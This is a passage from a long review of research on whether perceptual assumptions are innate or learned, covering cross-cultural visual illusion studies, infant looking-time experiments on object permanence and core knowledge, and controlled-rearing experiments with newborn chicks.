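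Amir and Firestone stress that Himba adults nonetheless showed the illusion. They are also cautious about a report that the illusion was stronger in villagers who had visited a town even once, because people chose to make these trips, often for reasons such as health, and those who had gone more often did not show a stronger effect.

The Ebbinghaus illusion grows stronger during childhood, even in Britain, whereas the Müller-Lyer illusion is usually stronger in children than in adults. We can therefore infer little about one illusion from evidence that culture influences the other. Amir and Firestone take the weaker Müller-Lyer illusion in adults as a sign that experience does not create it, but people could also acquire the illusion before the age of five and then partly overcome it.

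### Different tests, or different habits of attention

Groups can get different results because researchers tested them differently. Bressan and Kramer (2021) found in *Most Findings Obtained With Untimed Visual Illusions Are Confounded* that some illusions weaken with longer viewing and others do not. If villagers take longer over an unfamiliar task than students used to taking tests, a difference in viewing time could look like a difference in perception. Viewing time might explain a modest gap in the Ebbinghaus illusion, but it seems unlikely to explain the Coffer results, in which 3% of one group and 96% of the other reported circles first.

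Vocabulary is not a convincing explanation either. De Fockert and colleagues described the Himba as having no words for geometric shapes, but Amir and Firestone cite later work in which most Himba participants used words for shapes such as rectangles. Schooling is another possible explanation, since city dwellers read more, but a large study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* found that learning to read had no effect on the illusions it tested.

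Villages and cities differ in many other ways, including their pictures, screens and visual clutter. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* therefore cautions against attributing the Coffer result to the shapes of buildings without more research. It also reports that Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, found no strong difference between Americans and Chinese people in the Ebbinghaus illusion, although his team did find differences in how people described pictures. The illusion result does not contradict the Himba work, because neither of Frank's groups lived in remote villages.

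Differences in attention could also explain why some groups are less susceptible to visual illusions. Rivers suspected that Murray Islanders concentrated on the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and people who can ignore the fins should make smaller errors. The Himba are better than Westerners at focusing on relevant information and ignoring distractions. This could weaken the Ebbinghaus illusion for them even if the circles would look the same to both groups if they attended to the figure in the same way.

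Bremner and colleagues used age to test whether the difference between British and Himba people comes from the ability to ignore distractions or from a perceptual bias towards taking in surroundings. The ability to ignore distractions keeps improving into early adulthood, so if it caused the difference, the gap should have kept widening. The gap was stable from the age of 9 or 10, and the researchers concluded that the groups differ in perceptual bias. This argument assumes that the ability to ignore distractions develops on the same timetable in both groups, and they based that timetable on earlier studies from elsewhere.

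Children could learn which parts of a scene to look at without learning that the world contains many right angles, so a bias towards the surroundings would not be a prior about the world. Other explanations of the Müller-Lyer illusion also need no assumption about corners or depth. The visual system might average the length of the line with the length of the whole figure, or blur the ends of the line into the fins. These explanations fit the versions with curves and dots better than Gregory's does. If one of them is right, the comparison between the San and people in Evanston did not test a learned assumption about buildings.

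### Evolution or individual learning

The measurements by Howe and Purves show that someone who expected lines with spreading fins to be longer would usually be right, even in open country. As with other priors that match the environment, either natural selection or individual learning could have produced this expectation, so the measurements do not settle whether any relevant assumption is innate. Henrich and colleagues cited the study as evidence that the mind adjusts to its surroundings. Amir and Firestone think evolution is at least as plausible an explanation, and Howe and Purves chose scenes without buildings because they thought such scenes had mattered most in human evolution.

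Either way, the San should see the illusion, since the Kalahari also has natural scenes. Their low score therefore counts against both versions, unless the test measured something else. People blind from birth are better evidence, because those who feel the illusion in raised lines cannot have learned it from looking at landscapes. But their illusion could also come from averaging nearby lengths, in which case its match with landscape statistics would be a coincidence. Amir and Firestone do not claim that landscapes are the cause.

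An intermediate position is that people inherit a mechanism and experience adjusts its strength. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis for White's Illusion* (2026) applies this view to an illusion in which identical grey patches look lighter or darker depending on the black and white stripes around them. It proposes a shared, evolved mechanism whose settings could vary between individuals and groups. This fits nearly any pattern of cultural differences, so comparisons between cultures would support the proposal only if they showed which experiences change the settings and by how much.

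A better test would measure the size of the illusion in village and town children from the same population. Amir and Firestone recommend translating the instructions into the local language and back, using testers who do not know the hypothesis, and setting rules in advance for excluding participants. Showing the displays for a fixed time would also address Bressan and Kramer's objection. If the town children still made larger errors, their surroundings would be the most likely cause, although families who move to town may differ from those who stay.

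## Experiments with infants

Babies cannot report what they see, but they choose where to look and for how long. Researchers use these choices to test for assumptions within months, or even days, of birth, when babies have had much less time to learn than adults.

### What looking time measures

A baby shown the same display repeatedly looks at it for less and less time, which psychologists call habituation. If the baby looks longer again when the display changes, it must have noticed the change. Experimenters usually wait to change the display until looking time over three successive trials has fallen to half of what it was over the first three. A baby who starts with looks of 20, 18 and 16 seconds, 54 in total, counts as habituated once three successive trials total 27 seconds or less.

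The violation-of-expectation test compares how long a baby looks at a possible event, such as a ball stopping at a wall, and at a matched impossible one, such as a ball seeming to pass through the wall. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that the baby expected something else. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, explain that ordinary habituation relies on babies looking longer at things that are new to them, while this test relies on them looking longer at events that go against what they expect. Researchers often describe babies who look longer at the impossible event as surprised, although the test measures only their attention.

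Babies may look longer at an impossible event for reasons other than its impossibility. It may contain more movement than the possible event, and babies sometimes prefer a familiar sight that they have not finished taking in. Experimenters therefore add control conditions that keep these features but remove the impossibility. In an experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a window in its upper half but never appeared in the window. Babies aged five and a half months looked longer at this than at the same event with a rabbit too short to be seen in the window. Other babies first saw two identical rabbits standing on either side of the screen, which hinted that the trick used two rabbits. These babies looked equally long at both events. Both groups saw the same test events, so a simple preference for tall rabbits does not explain the result.

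### The partly hidden rod

Adults who see a table partly hidden by a chair perceive one whole table, not separate pieces. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested whether babies do the same, using 32 infants with an average age of just under four months. Half of them watched a slanted rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once these babies had habituated, the researchers removed the block and showed them a complete rod on some trials and two short rods separated by a gap on others. The two short rods should look new to a baby who had perceived a single rod behind the block.

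Looking time rose by 32.2 seconds for the broken rod and by 0.6 seconds for the complete one. The other 16 babies had habituated to a display in which only the top of the rod moved. Their looking time rose by about 8 seconds for each test display, so the broken rod was not more interesting in itself.

The preference disappeared when the rod stood still. Looking time rose by 4.6 seconds for the broken rod and 3.5 seconds for the complete one, which is not a reliable difference. Because the visible ends had the same colour and lined up exactly, this result counted against the Gestalt psychologists, who held that the brain automatically organises what people see into the simplest and most regular shapes. Kellman and Spelke suggested that babies might instead have an inborn conception of objects as connected things that move as units. In a later experiment that Spelke (2024) describes in *Précis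 of What Babies Know*, babies sat in a moving chair. They saw a connected rod when the rod itself moved, even if it stayed in the same place in their view, but not when the rod was still and only its image moved. They were therefore using movement in the world, not just movement on the retina.

Experiments with newborns complicate the case for an inborn conception. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues reported that newborns who had watched the moving rod and block looked longer at the complete rod, as if they had seen two pieces. In 1995 Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found that two-month-olds did see a connected rod when the block was narrower. These results suggest that the ability develops after birth, through learning or maturation. But Spelke cites a 2006 experiment in which newborns perceived the whole rod when it moved in rapid jumps, like a figure under a strobe light. The superior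 colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex, responds to this kind of motion. Newborns may therefore be able to join the pieces but fail to do so when the rod moves smoothly, because they cannot yet see smooth motion well enough.

### Piaget and the rotating screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that young babies do not know that objects still exist when out of sight, and that they gradually construct this knowledge over about the first two years by acting on things and coordinating their actions. He wrote that a vanished object is at first "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes". His main evidence was that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, even if they can lift cloths and grasp toys.

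Piaget knew that younger babies sometimes look for a moving object further along its path, or reach for something they have dropped. He interpreted this as repeating or extending an action that had produced the object before. To test his theory, researchers needed a task in which a baby could show object permanence without continuing an earlier action.

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) devised such a task and tried it with 21 babies with an average age of 5 months and 12 days. The babies habituated to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. The researchers then placed a yellow box behind the screen, which hid the box as it rose. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone,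 and then swung back to reveal the box. The researchers produced this effect with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage with no box.

The babies looked longer at the impossible event, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about four times in 10,000. Babies who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the 120-degree movement, because it was new to them. The researchers concluded that the babies knew the box still existed and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

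To check whether babies just prefer a bigger movement, the team tested 22 more with the box beside the screen, so that both movements were possible. These babies had no overall preference, although those who saw the 180-degree movement first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. Baillargeon later obtained the original result with babies of four and a half months and with three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

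### Size at birth and shading at seven months

Size constancy is present much earlier. In 1990 Slater, Anne Mattock and Elizabeth Brown studied newborns about two days old. When the babies chose between cubes of different sizes at different distances, they preferred whichever cast the larger image on the retina. The researchers then repeatedly showed babies one cube at varying distances, so that the size of its image kept changing. In the test, the babies saw a 5.1 cm wide cube at 30.5 cm and a 10.2 cm wide cube at 61 cm. The two cast images of the same size, but the babies looked much longer at the cube whose real size was new.

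Newborns can therefore take distance into account after very little visual experience. This is hard to reconcile with Berkeley's claim that people learn to judge distance by sight through touch, because two-day-old babies have hardly reached for anything.

The ability to see shape from shading appears much later. In 1985 Carl Granrud, Albert Yonas and Elizabeth Opland showed babies a surface with a real bump and a real dent in it, and a photograph of the same surface. Babies reach for whatever seems nearer, so their reaching showed whether they saw the bump as closer than the dent. They wore a patch over one eye, because the difference between the two eyes' views would have revealed that the photograph was flat. At five months, babies reached for the real bump but showed no preference in the photograph. At seven months, they also reached for the bump in the photograph, where only shading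 indicated it.

Other cues in still pictures seem to follow a similar timetable. *Gestalt relations and object perception* (2017) describes research in which babies perceived illusory contours, edges that people see where none are drawn, at seven months but not at five. Well before that age, babies can use motion to work out how surfaces are arranged. According to Spelke, most start to use the difference between their two eyes' views at 10 to 20 weeks.

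The photograph experiment does not show when babies acquire the light-from-above prior. To see the bump, a baby must be able to use shading and must assume something about where the light comes from. Five-month-olds might lack either one. Seven-month-olds must make such an assumption, at least for an upright picture, but they could have learned it during seven months under the sky and ceiling lamps. The late onset also does not show that babies learn to use shading, since the relevant parts of the brain might simply mature at that age.

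### The core knowledge proposal

Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, both American psychologists, developed results like these into the core knowledge proposal. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, state it as a claim about development. A few principles guide babies' earliest reasoning about objects, and these principles stay in place for life while people add further beliefs around them. For objects, the principles are:

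- **Cohesion:** an object is a connected body that moves as a whole.
- **Continuity:** an object moves along one unbroken path through space and time.
- **Solidity:** two objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time.
- **Contact:** inanimate objects affect each other's motion only by touching.

The moving rod is evidence for cohesion. For solidity, Spelke and colleagues report that two-and-a-half-month-olds looked longer when a ball that had rolled behind a screen turned up on the far side of a barrier. *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a continuity experiment with 24 babies of about four months and two separate screens. Some babies saw an object pass behind both screens and appear in the gap between them. Others saw nothing in the gap, as if one object had stopped behind the first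 screen and another had come out from behind the second. Their later looking times suggested that the first group had perceived one object and the second group two.

According to Cain, Carey proposes three systems, for objects, agents and number. In *What Babies Know* (2022), Spelke proposes six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometric form. Both hold that the systems contain abstract concepts, such as the concept of an object that continues to exist when out of sight. Carey argues that nobody has managed to define most concepts in sensory terms, so babies could not have built them from sensations alone.

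Early onset is their other main argument for innateness. If babies know something before they could have had the experience needed to learn it, they cannot have learned it. This argument is especially strong against Piaget, since four-month-olds have barely begun to reach for things and cannot have learned about solidity by moving them around.

Spelke and colleagues also tested the prediction that babies grasp continuity before inertia. The prediction assumes that early principles stay at the centre of adult reasoning. Adults sometimes make mistakes about inertia, for instance by predicting that an object dropped from a moving carrier will fall straight down. But in published experiments of this kind, Spelke and colleagues found no adult who drew a path with a gap in it or one that passed through another object. Babies' actions suggest the opposite order, since they follow smoothly moving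 objects with their eyes long before they search sensibly for hidden ones. In the looking experiments, however, babies expected continuity and solidity in the first months, and they showed no expectation of smooth motion at four or six months and only a weak one at eight and ten.

The result is good evidence that looking and acting develop separately, but weaker evidence that continuity is innate, because a learner might well acquire the principles in this order too. Solid objects never jump across gaps, whereas moving objects often slow down or change direction, as Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues themselves point out. A regularity without exceptions should be easier to learn than one with many.

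Some of babies' mistakes are better explained by a specialised system for tracking objects. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Carey, ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe come out from behind a screen, one at a time and on opposite sides. When the screen went away, they were no more surprised to find one object than two, although other evidence showed that they had noticed the difference between a duck and a shoe. They seemed to count objects by tracking their paths, ignoring what the objects were.

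### Familiarity in the screen study

During habituation, babies in the rotating-screen study watched the screen turn through the full 180 degrees, so the impossible event was also the more familiar one. In 2000, Richard Bogartz, Jeanne Shinskey and Thomas Schilling argued that the babies may have looked longer at the full rotation because they had not finished taking in the moving screen and still preferred what they knew. They varied what five-and-a-half-month-olds saw beforehand and found that familiarity explained the looking times, with no contribution from impossibility. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen found that eight-month-olds who had not habituated looked longer at familiar events, while those who had habituated preferred new ones.

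The original experiment already answers part of this objection. All but one of the 21 babies met the criterion for habituation, and the control group had seen the same full rotation just as often without preferring it later. The results from babies of three and a half months also count against the objection. If a leftover preference for the familiar explained the result, the slow habituators, who had taken in less of the display, should have shown the effect, but the fast ones did. However, adding a box directly behind the screen might interrupt habituation more than adding one at the side, so the control does not rule out every version of the objection.

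Repeating the experiment in a different form has not settled the matter. *Permanence*, a set of lecture notes, describes a 2012 study in which Sylvain Sirois and Iain Jackson varied the angle of rotation and the presence of the box independently. The ten-month-olds they tested did not look longer at the impossible combination. But these babies were twice as old as those in the original experiment, watched computer animations instead of real objects, and had not habituated before the test.

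The case for early object permanence no longer depends on the rotating-screen experiment, however. Four-month-olds who had not gone through habituation looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen than when it disappeared inside a container. This difference disappeared when the object was small enough to fit behind the screen. A preference for a familiar rotation cannot explain these results. Bogartz and colleagues' criticism remains a good reason not to rely on any single looking-time experiment.

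### Why babies who know do not reach

If five-month-olds know that a hidden toy still exists, their failure to look for it needs explaining. Baillargeon and colleagues suggested that babies of this age cannot yet perform one action in order to make another possible, such as lifting a cloth to grasp a toy. Piaget had dated this skill to about nine months, when babies begin to search for hidden objects. The suggestion also fits reports that young babies reach for objects in the dark, where they do not have to move anything out of the way.

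In 1997, Yuko Munakata and colleagues tested whether difficulty in combining actions explains why babies fail to retrieve hidden toys. They taught seven-month-olds the actions needed to retrieve a toy from under a cover. The babies used these actions more often when the cover was transparent than when it was opaque, so difficulty in combining actions cannot be the whole explanation. Munakata and colleagues proposed that memory of a hidden object strengthens gradually, and that a weak memory may be enough to make a baby look longer but not to guide a reach. On this view, object permanence is a matter of degree.

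Two-year-olds' search errors are harder to explain, because children of that age can open a door or lift a lid. In a 2000 experiment by Neil Berthier, Rachel Keen and colleagues, a ball rolled down a ramp behind a panel with four doors. A wall across the ramp stopped the ball, and the top of the wall was visible above the panel. Two-year-olds did little better than guessing which door to open, whereas most three-year-olds chose correctly. In the same year, Bruce Hood, Carey and Sandeep Prasada found that two-year-olds who saw a ball drop behind a screen searched for it beneath a solid shelf that it could not have passed through.

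Keen later suggested that the tasks make different demands. A baby in a looking experiment sees the outcome and only has to notice that something is wrong with it, while a child at the doors has to predict the outcome and use that prediction to choose a door. This explanation is consistent with the early findings but limits what can be concluded from them. Babies may have a system that reacts when one solid object seems to pass through another, without being able to use solidity to work out where something is. Spelke accepts a limit of this sort, describing core knowledge as automatic, unconscious and distinct from explicit belief.

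### How reliable the effects are

Infant experiments are usually small, and small samples can easily exaggerate an effect. Kellman and Spelke, for example, had 16 babies in each group. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 violation-of-expectation studies of 1,899 babies aged 3 to 12 months. On average, babies looked about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how much looking times vary). The effect was positive in 62 of the studies. Researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished, and two methods of correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations.

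The analysis also tested whether babies react only to visual novelty. It measured how much longer babies in the same experiments looked at a new but possible event than at the one they had grown used to. This effect was about as large as the effect for unexpected events, at 0.24, but different factors predicted it. Babies who habituated faster reacted more strongly to new sights, but no more strongly to unexpected events. If both reactions came from one process, habituation speed should have affected both. These results support the method in general, but the studies date from 2005 onwards and most concern the behaviour of agents, so they do not test the findings from the rod and screen experiments.

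Pupils often widen when people see something surprising, but Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, did not find consistent widening across different tasks in infants aged 9 to 10 months. The infants may have had no general reaction to violated expectations, or pupil size may be a poor way to detect one.

A small study of babies' social preferences produced a famous result that did not hold up when many laboratories repeated the experiment. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that 26 of 28 babies preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. In the joint replication, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), 49.34% of babies chose the helper, almost exactly what chance would produce. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis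 covering 4,036 babies and several kinds of helpful and harmful behaviour, puts the preference for helpful characters at 64%, with smaller effects in larger studies. The failed replication concerns one social preference and does not refute the findings about babies' expectations of objects, which rest on many different tasks, but it is a reason to want similar joint replications of the object studies. *ManyBabies 5*, another planned multi-laboratory project, aims to test when babies switch from preferring familiar sights to preferring new ones, which was the central question in the dispute over the screen.

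### Early is not the same as unlearned

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Spelke's summary of her book with 25 commentaries, and some critics disagreed with her for opposite reasons. Margolis and Laurence (2024), who are nativists, argue in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* that six innate systems are too few to explain where concepts come from. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that Spelke does not explain how core knowledge develops.

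Moore and Lewkowicz's complaint matters because most of these babies already had a lot of experience. A baby who is awake eight hours a day has spent about 1,300 hours looking at the world by the age tested in the screen study. In that time it has seen people walk behind furniture and come out again, and spoons stop at the bottom of bowls. Babies can also learn from very little experience. In 2003 Johnson, Dima Amso and Jonathan Slemmer found that four-month-olds rarely looked ahead to where a moving ball would emerge from behind a screen. After a few minutes of watching the ball move with nothing in its way, they looked ahead more often, much as six-month-olds do without training.

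Nativists can reply that the short training may have helped babies use an expectation they already had. They can also argue that a baby can only learn that the ball persisted if it has some way of treating the ball that went behind the screen and the ball that came out as the same thing. A learner might manage without this by trying to predict what it will see next, which is one reason researchers now give violation-of-expectation tests to artificial networks trained on video.

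Testing newborns limits how much they could have learned, but it does not rule out learning. The babies Slater tested had two days of visual experience, and they saw the cube at several distances during the experiment itself. However, their vision was blurred and they were sleepy for most of those two days, which left so little opportunity to learn that an unlearned basis for size constancy is the better explanation. No comparable result exists for solidity, where the youngest babies that Spelke and colleagues describe were two and a half months old.

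Even abilities that are ready at birth must develop somehow. Spelke points to recordings from fetal mice, in which retinal cells send the brain waves of activity that resemble the image motion an animal sees as it moves forward. She suggests that similar activity before birth might simulate solid objects moving and colliding, and so prepare the brain for real ones. Nobody has yet observed activity that simulates objects. If it happens, the brain would in a sense be learning from patterns it made itself rather than from experience of the world.

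Margoni and colleagues defend the violation-of-expectation test, but accept that a baby's having an expectation is usually little evidence of how the baby got it. Researchers have turned to chicks to control what an animal has seen before the test. Chicks seem to represent hidden objects soon after hatching.

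## Animals raised in controlled surroundings

Controlled rearing lets experimenters withhold an experience from an animal, or replace it with its opposite, and then test whether the animal still makes the assumption that the experience would normally support.

Few species suit the method. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, point out that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, so they see a large moving object from the start. They could learn a lot from this in a few days, since an hour in an altered visual world can change some of the cells that monkeys use to recognise objects. Chicks need no parent and can walk on their first day. Experimenters can incubate the eggs in darkness and use night-vision goggles to move the chicks to their cages before they have seen anything.

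Chicks also imprint, and according to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), exposure to an object during a sensitive period around hatching is enough for them to become attached to it. The object is usually the mother hen, but it can be a red ball or a shape on a screen. Because a chick tries to stay near its object, experimenters can find out what it recognises by recording where it stands, without training it. After the sensitive period, they can run over a hundred tests without changing the attachment much.

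### Chickens raised with light from below

In 1970 the American psychologist Wayne Hershberger raised chickens in cages lit from below. Bumps in these cages were bright underneath, so a bird that learned the direction of light from experience should have expected it to come from below. Hershberger trained the chickens to tell bumps from dents and then tested them with pictures that distinguished the two by shading. They responded as if the light came from above.

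Unlike the adults and babies in other experiments, Hershberger's chickens had never lived under overhead light, so their assumption that light comes from above must have had another source. Wiring that treats any patch with a bright top as a bump would produce the same behaviour, so the result does not show that the chickens represented a lamp or a sky.

Hershberger's result with chickens is compatible with the retraining of human adults, since an inborn prior can still be adjustable. Touching misleading discs also shifted the adults' assumed light direction by only about 10 degrees, whereas the chickens would have had to reverse their assumption completely.

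Seriès and Seitz say that default expectations such as this one usually reflect long-term learning but may be innate. Hershberger's result favours an innate expectation in chickens. It is weaker evidence about people, since even chimpanzees seem to assume a different light direction from ours.

### Hidden objects in a virtual room

Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues automated controlled rearing. Each of their chicks lives alone in a chamber with no solid objects and a computer screen at each end. Its food is grain because a heap of grain, unlike a solid object, does not keep its shape. A camera in the ceiling tracks the chick day and night.

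Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, used such chambers to test whether chicks need to see things disappear and reappear before they expect hidden objects to persist. For four days, eight chicks saw a red, three-lobed object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, and nothing passed in front of it.

The tests began on the fifth day. When the chick walked up to its object, two virtual screens rose from the floor, one on each side of it. In some trials the object moved behind one of the screens. In others a screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back, so the chick had to work out that the object had moved with the screen. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes while the computer recorded which screen the chick stood near.

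The chicks spent more time near the correct screen both when the object moved (Cohen's d = 2.31) and when the screen moved (d = 1.45). Cohen's d is the average preference beyond chance divided by how much the chicks differed from each other. In the first minute, all eight chicks favoured the correct screen when the object moved, and seven did when the screen moved. The preference weakened in the second minute.

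These effects are much larger than the average of 0.29 in looking-time studies of infants, but the comparison is misleading because d depends on how much scores vary between subjects as well as on the size of the preference. If chicks spend 63% of their time near the correct screen, 13 percentage points above chance, d is 0.37 when the standard deviation between chicks is 35 points and 1.3 when it is 10 points. Each chick completed about 1,350 trials on average, which removes most of the random variation from its score and makes d larger even if the preference is modest.

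The chicks had never seen one object hide another, but they may have had other evidence that unseen things persist. A chick that turned away from its object and then turned back would usually have found it still there. Chicks have a very wide field of view, so they would have lost sight of objects in this way less often than babies do.

### Objects that reappear in the wrong place

In the second experiment, some chicks saw evidence against object permanence. Four chicks lived in a natural world, where the object went behind one of two screens and was still there when the screens sank into the floor. Another four lived in an unnatural world, where it always turned up behind the other screen. Over four days each chick saw thousands of these events. The two worlds were equally predictable, so a chick in the unnatural world that simply learned what usually happens should have learned to go to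 the opposite screen.

The screens stayed up throughout the tests, so the chicks got no further information about where the object was. Chicks from both worlds stood nearer the screen that the object had gone behind, with an effect size of 2.29 in the natural group and 2.00 in the unnatural group. All eight chicks showed this preference in the first minute.

Four chicks per group is a very small sample, though the roughly 1,660 trials per chick leave little doubt about what each one did. The experiment shows that the four chicks in the unnatural group did not learn the unnatural rule, but it cannot show that chicks in general are unable to. If half of all chicks could learn it, a group of four would contain no learners one time in sixteen. The experiment also cannot rule out that the unnatural world had some effect. In the first minute the effect size was 5.59 in the natural group and 2.48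 in the unnatural group, but the sample is too small to tell whether that difference is meaningful.

Other laboratories have used real objects and reached broadly similar conclusions. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) let chicks choose between two screens after their imprinted object had disappeared. The chicks chose the screen whose height, width or slant left room for the object behind it, even if they had never been able to touch it. Szabo, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, found that eight-day-old chicks reacted differently when an object was unexpectedly present than when it was unexpectedly absent. However, *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, describes experiments in which chicks had trouble using a ball's direction of movement to predict where it would stop out of sight. It suggests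 that chicks do better when the hidden thing is a social companion.

### What chicks still need to see

Chicks seem to need to see ordinary motion to develop object permanence, but they don't need to see objects being hidden. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) ran four experiments in similar chambers. Chicks that had never seen one object hide another developed object permanence within a few days, but chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place did not.

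Wood and colleagues make this qualification themselves, and do not claim that object permanence withstands every kind of experience. But they do conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. Their data don't establish this, because every chick that passed their tests had first spent four days watching an object move smoothly.

Smooth motion could play several roles. It might teach chicks that objects move along unbroken paths, which they then expect of hidden objects too. The unnatural world is a problem for this explanation, because chicks there saw smooth motion in the open but an impossible jump whenever the object was hidden, and a learner that relied on what it had seen should have come to expect both. Smooth motion might instead maintain an existing ability, as visual experience may do for shape from shading in children who gain sight late. Or chicks that see only jumps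 may never form a stable representation of any one object, and so have nothing to look for behind the screen.

### Waves in the retina before birth

A chick could hatch with an expectation of continuous motion even if its genes did not specify each connection in its brain. The genes might instead supply a source of activity and a rule for learning from it.

Wood and colleagues, like Spelke, point to retinal waves as the source. Each wave is a connected patch of activity that travels along an unbroken path, much as the image of a moving object does.

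Under the learning rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the connection from one neuron to another grows stronger when the first fires just before the second. Suppose ten brain cells sit in a row, with adjacent cells receiving signals from adjacent spots on the retina. A wave sweeping along the row makes cell 4 fire just before cell 5 and well before cell 9. After many waves, cell 4 has a strong connection to cell 5 and little or no connection to cell 9. When the image of a real object later reaches cell 4, it prepares cell 5 to fire but not cell 9. The network is now biased towards smooth motion over jumps, although nothing in it resembles a stored belief that objects move smoothly. Simulated networks that combine waves with this rule develop biases that help them with visual tasks.

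This explains an expectation about visible motion better than object permanence, because a retinal wave never passes behind anything. The brain would also need a way to keep its record of an object active once the image has gone. Wood and colleagues did not record or alter the waves in their chicks. Disrupting the waves in the egg and then testing the chicks with the two screens would be a much stronger test of the idea.

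Retinal waves might give chicks the expectation, but they do not explain why it survived thousands of counterexamples. Wood and colleagues suggest that the reason is a critical period, a stage of development after which experience can no longer shape part of the brain, or shapes it much less. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that closing one of a kitten's eyes for a few days during the fourth and fifth weeks of life was enough for most cells in the visual cortex to stop responding normally to that eye, but closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. If the circuits that track objects have a critical period that ends around hatching, later events cannot undo the expectation that the waves produced. But those circuits cannot be completely fixed by then, since visible jumps in the first days of life still impair object permanence.

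In *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain function and AI, suggests instead that the chicks' behaviour comes from a fixed circuit that does not learn. The circuit is probably in the optic tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes and head towards interesting events. It might keep a running estimate of where there is something worth approaching, and move that estimate along with any motion in the image. The estimate would then stay at a screen when the object goes behind it, and move with the screen if the two slide away together. Such a circuit works well only in a world where things do not teleport, so evolution would have built object permanence into it.

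Byrnes offers this as a hunch. It explains both kinds of trial in the first experiment and the chicks' failure to learn the unnatural rule. It is harder to reconcile with the results from the chicks raised with jumping objects, because a fixed circuit should not depend on what a chick has seen unless experience sets some of its parameters.

### Recognising one object from new angles

Chicks raised with a single object also learn to recognise it from angles they have never seen. Wood (2013) tested this with 35 chicks in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations*. According to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), each chick spent a week seeing one virtual object rock back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, that object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the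 other, and a computer recorded which one the chick stayed near. The familiar object was shown from the original range of angles and from 11 new ranges.

The chicks recognised their object from all the new views, even when a new view differed more from the original, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did. They were therefore not simply choosing the picture that looked most like what they had seen before.

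Wood and Wood made the task harder by showing ten chicks only three still images of an object, from angles 15 degrees apart, with the image changing abruptly once a second. In the tests, the object appeared from 27 ranges of angles, while an unfamiliar object always appeared in the pose most similar to the images the chicks knew. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object on 59% of trials. This is reliably above chance, but low enough to suggest that such poor input limits what chicks learn.

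In three experiments reported in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a solid-looking object learned to recognise it, but chicks raised with a line drawing of the same object did not, even when the drawing rotated through 360 degrees. Chicks therefore do not hatch with a general ability to extract shape from any picture.

The recognition results are compatible with either nativism or empiricism. Nativists can argue that one object, seen from one side, is too little to learn from without inborn help. Pandey and colleagues reply that a chick gathers thousands of different images as it walks around its chamber, and report that artificial networks trained on simulated versions of those images also learned to recognise the object.

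### A disputed failure to learn sequences

Empiricists often appeal to statistical learning, the ability to pick up which things tend to occur together. In 2016 Chiara Santolin and colleagues reported that newly hatched chicks have this ability for sequences of shapes. The shapes came in pairs. The second shape in a pair always followed the first, but the order of the pairs varied. After watching for two hours, the chicks preferred a sequence with a new order.

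Wood, Johnson and Wood (2019), in *Automated Study Challenges the Existence of a Foundational Statistical-Learning Ability*, tried to reproduce this result with far more data per bird. Twelve chicks watched such a sequence for a week. They then spent 49.4% of their time with the familiar order, almost exactly chance, but 65.2% with familiar shapes when the alternative was new shapes. A preregistered second experiment with 24 chicks copied the original timings more closely. Those chicks spent 49.7% of their time with the familiar order, and no individual chick showed a preference either way.

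Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex*, replied with an experiment on 128 chicks of a different strain. Females spent 64% of their time near the familiar sequence, while males spent 46%, which is not reliably different from chance. Santolin and colleagues argue that in some strains females prefer familiar things and males prefer slightly new ones, so a mixed-sex group could average 50%. Wood and colleagues had used a breed whose sex is nearly impossible to tell by eye.

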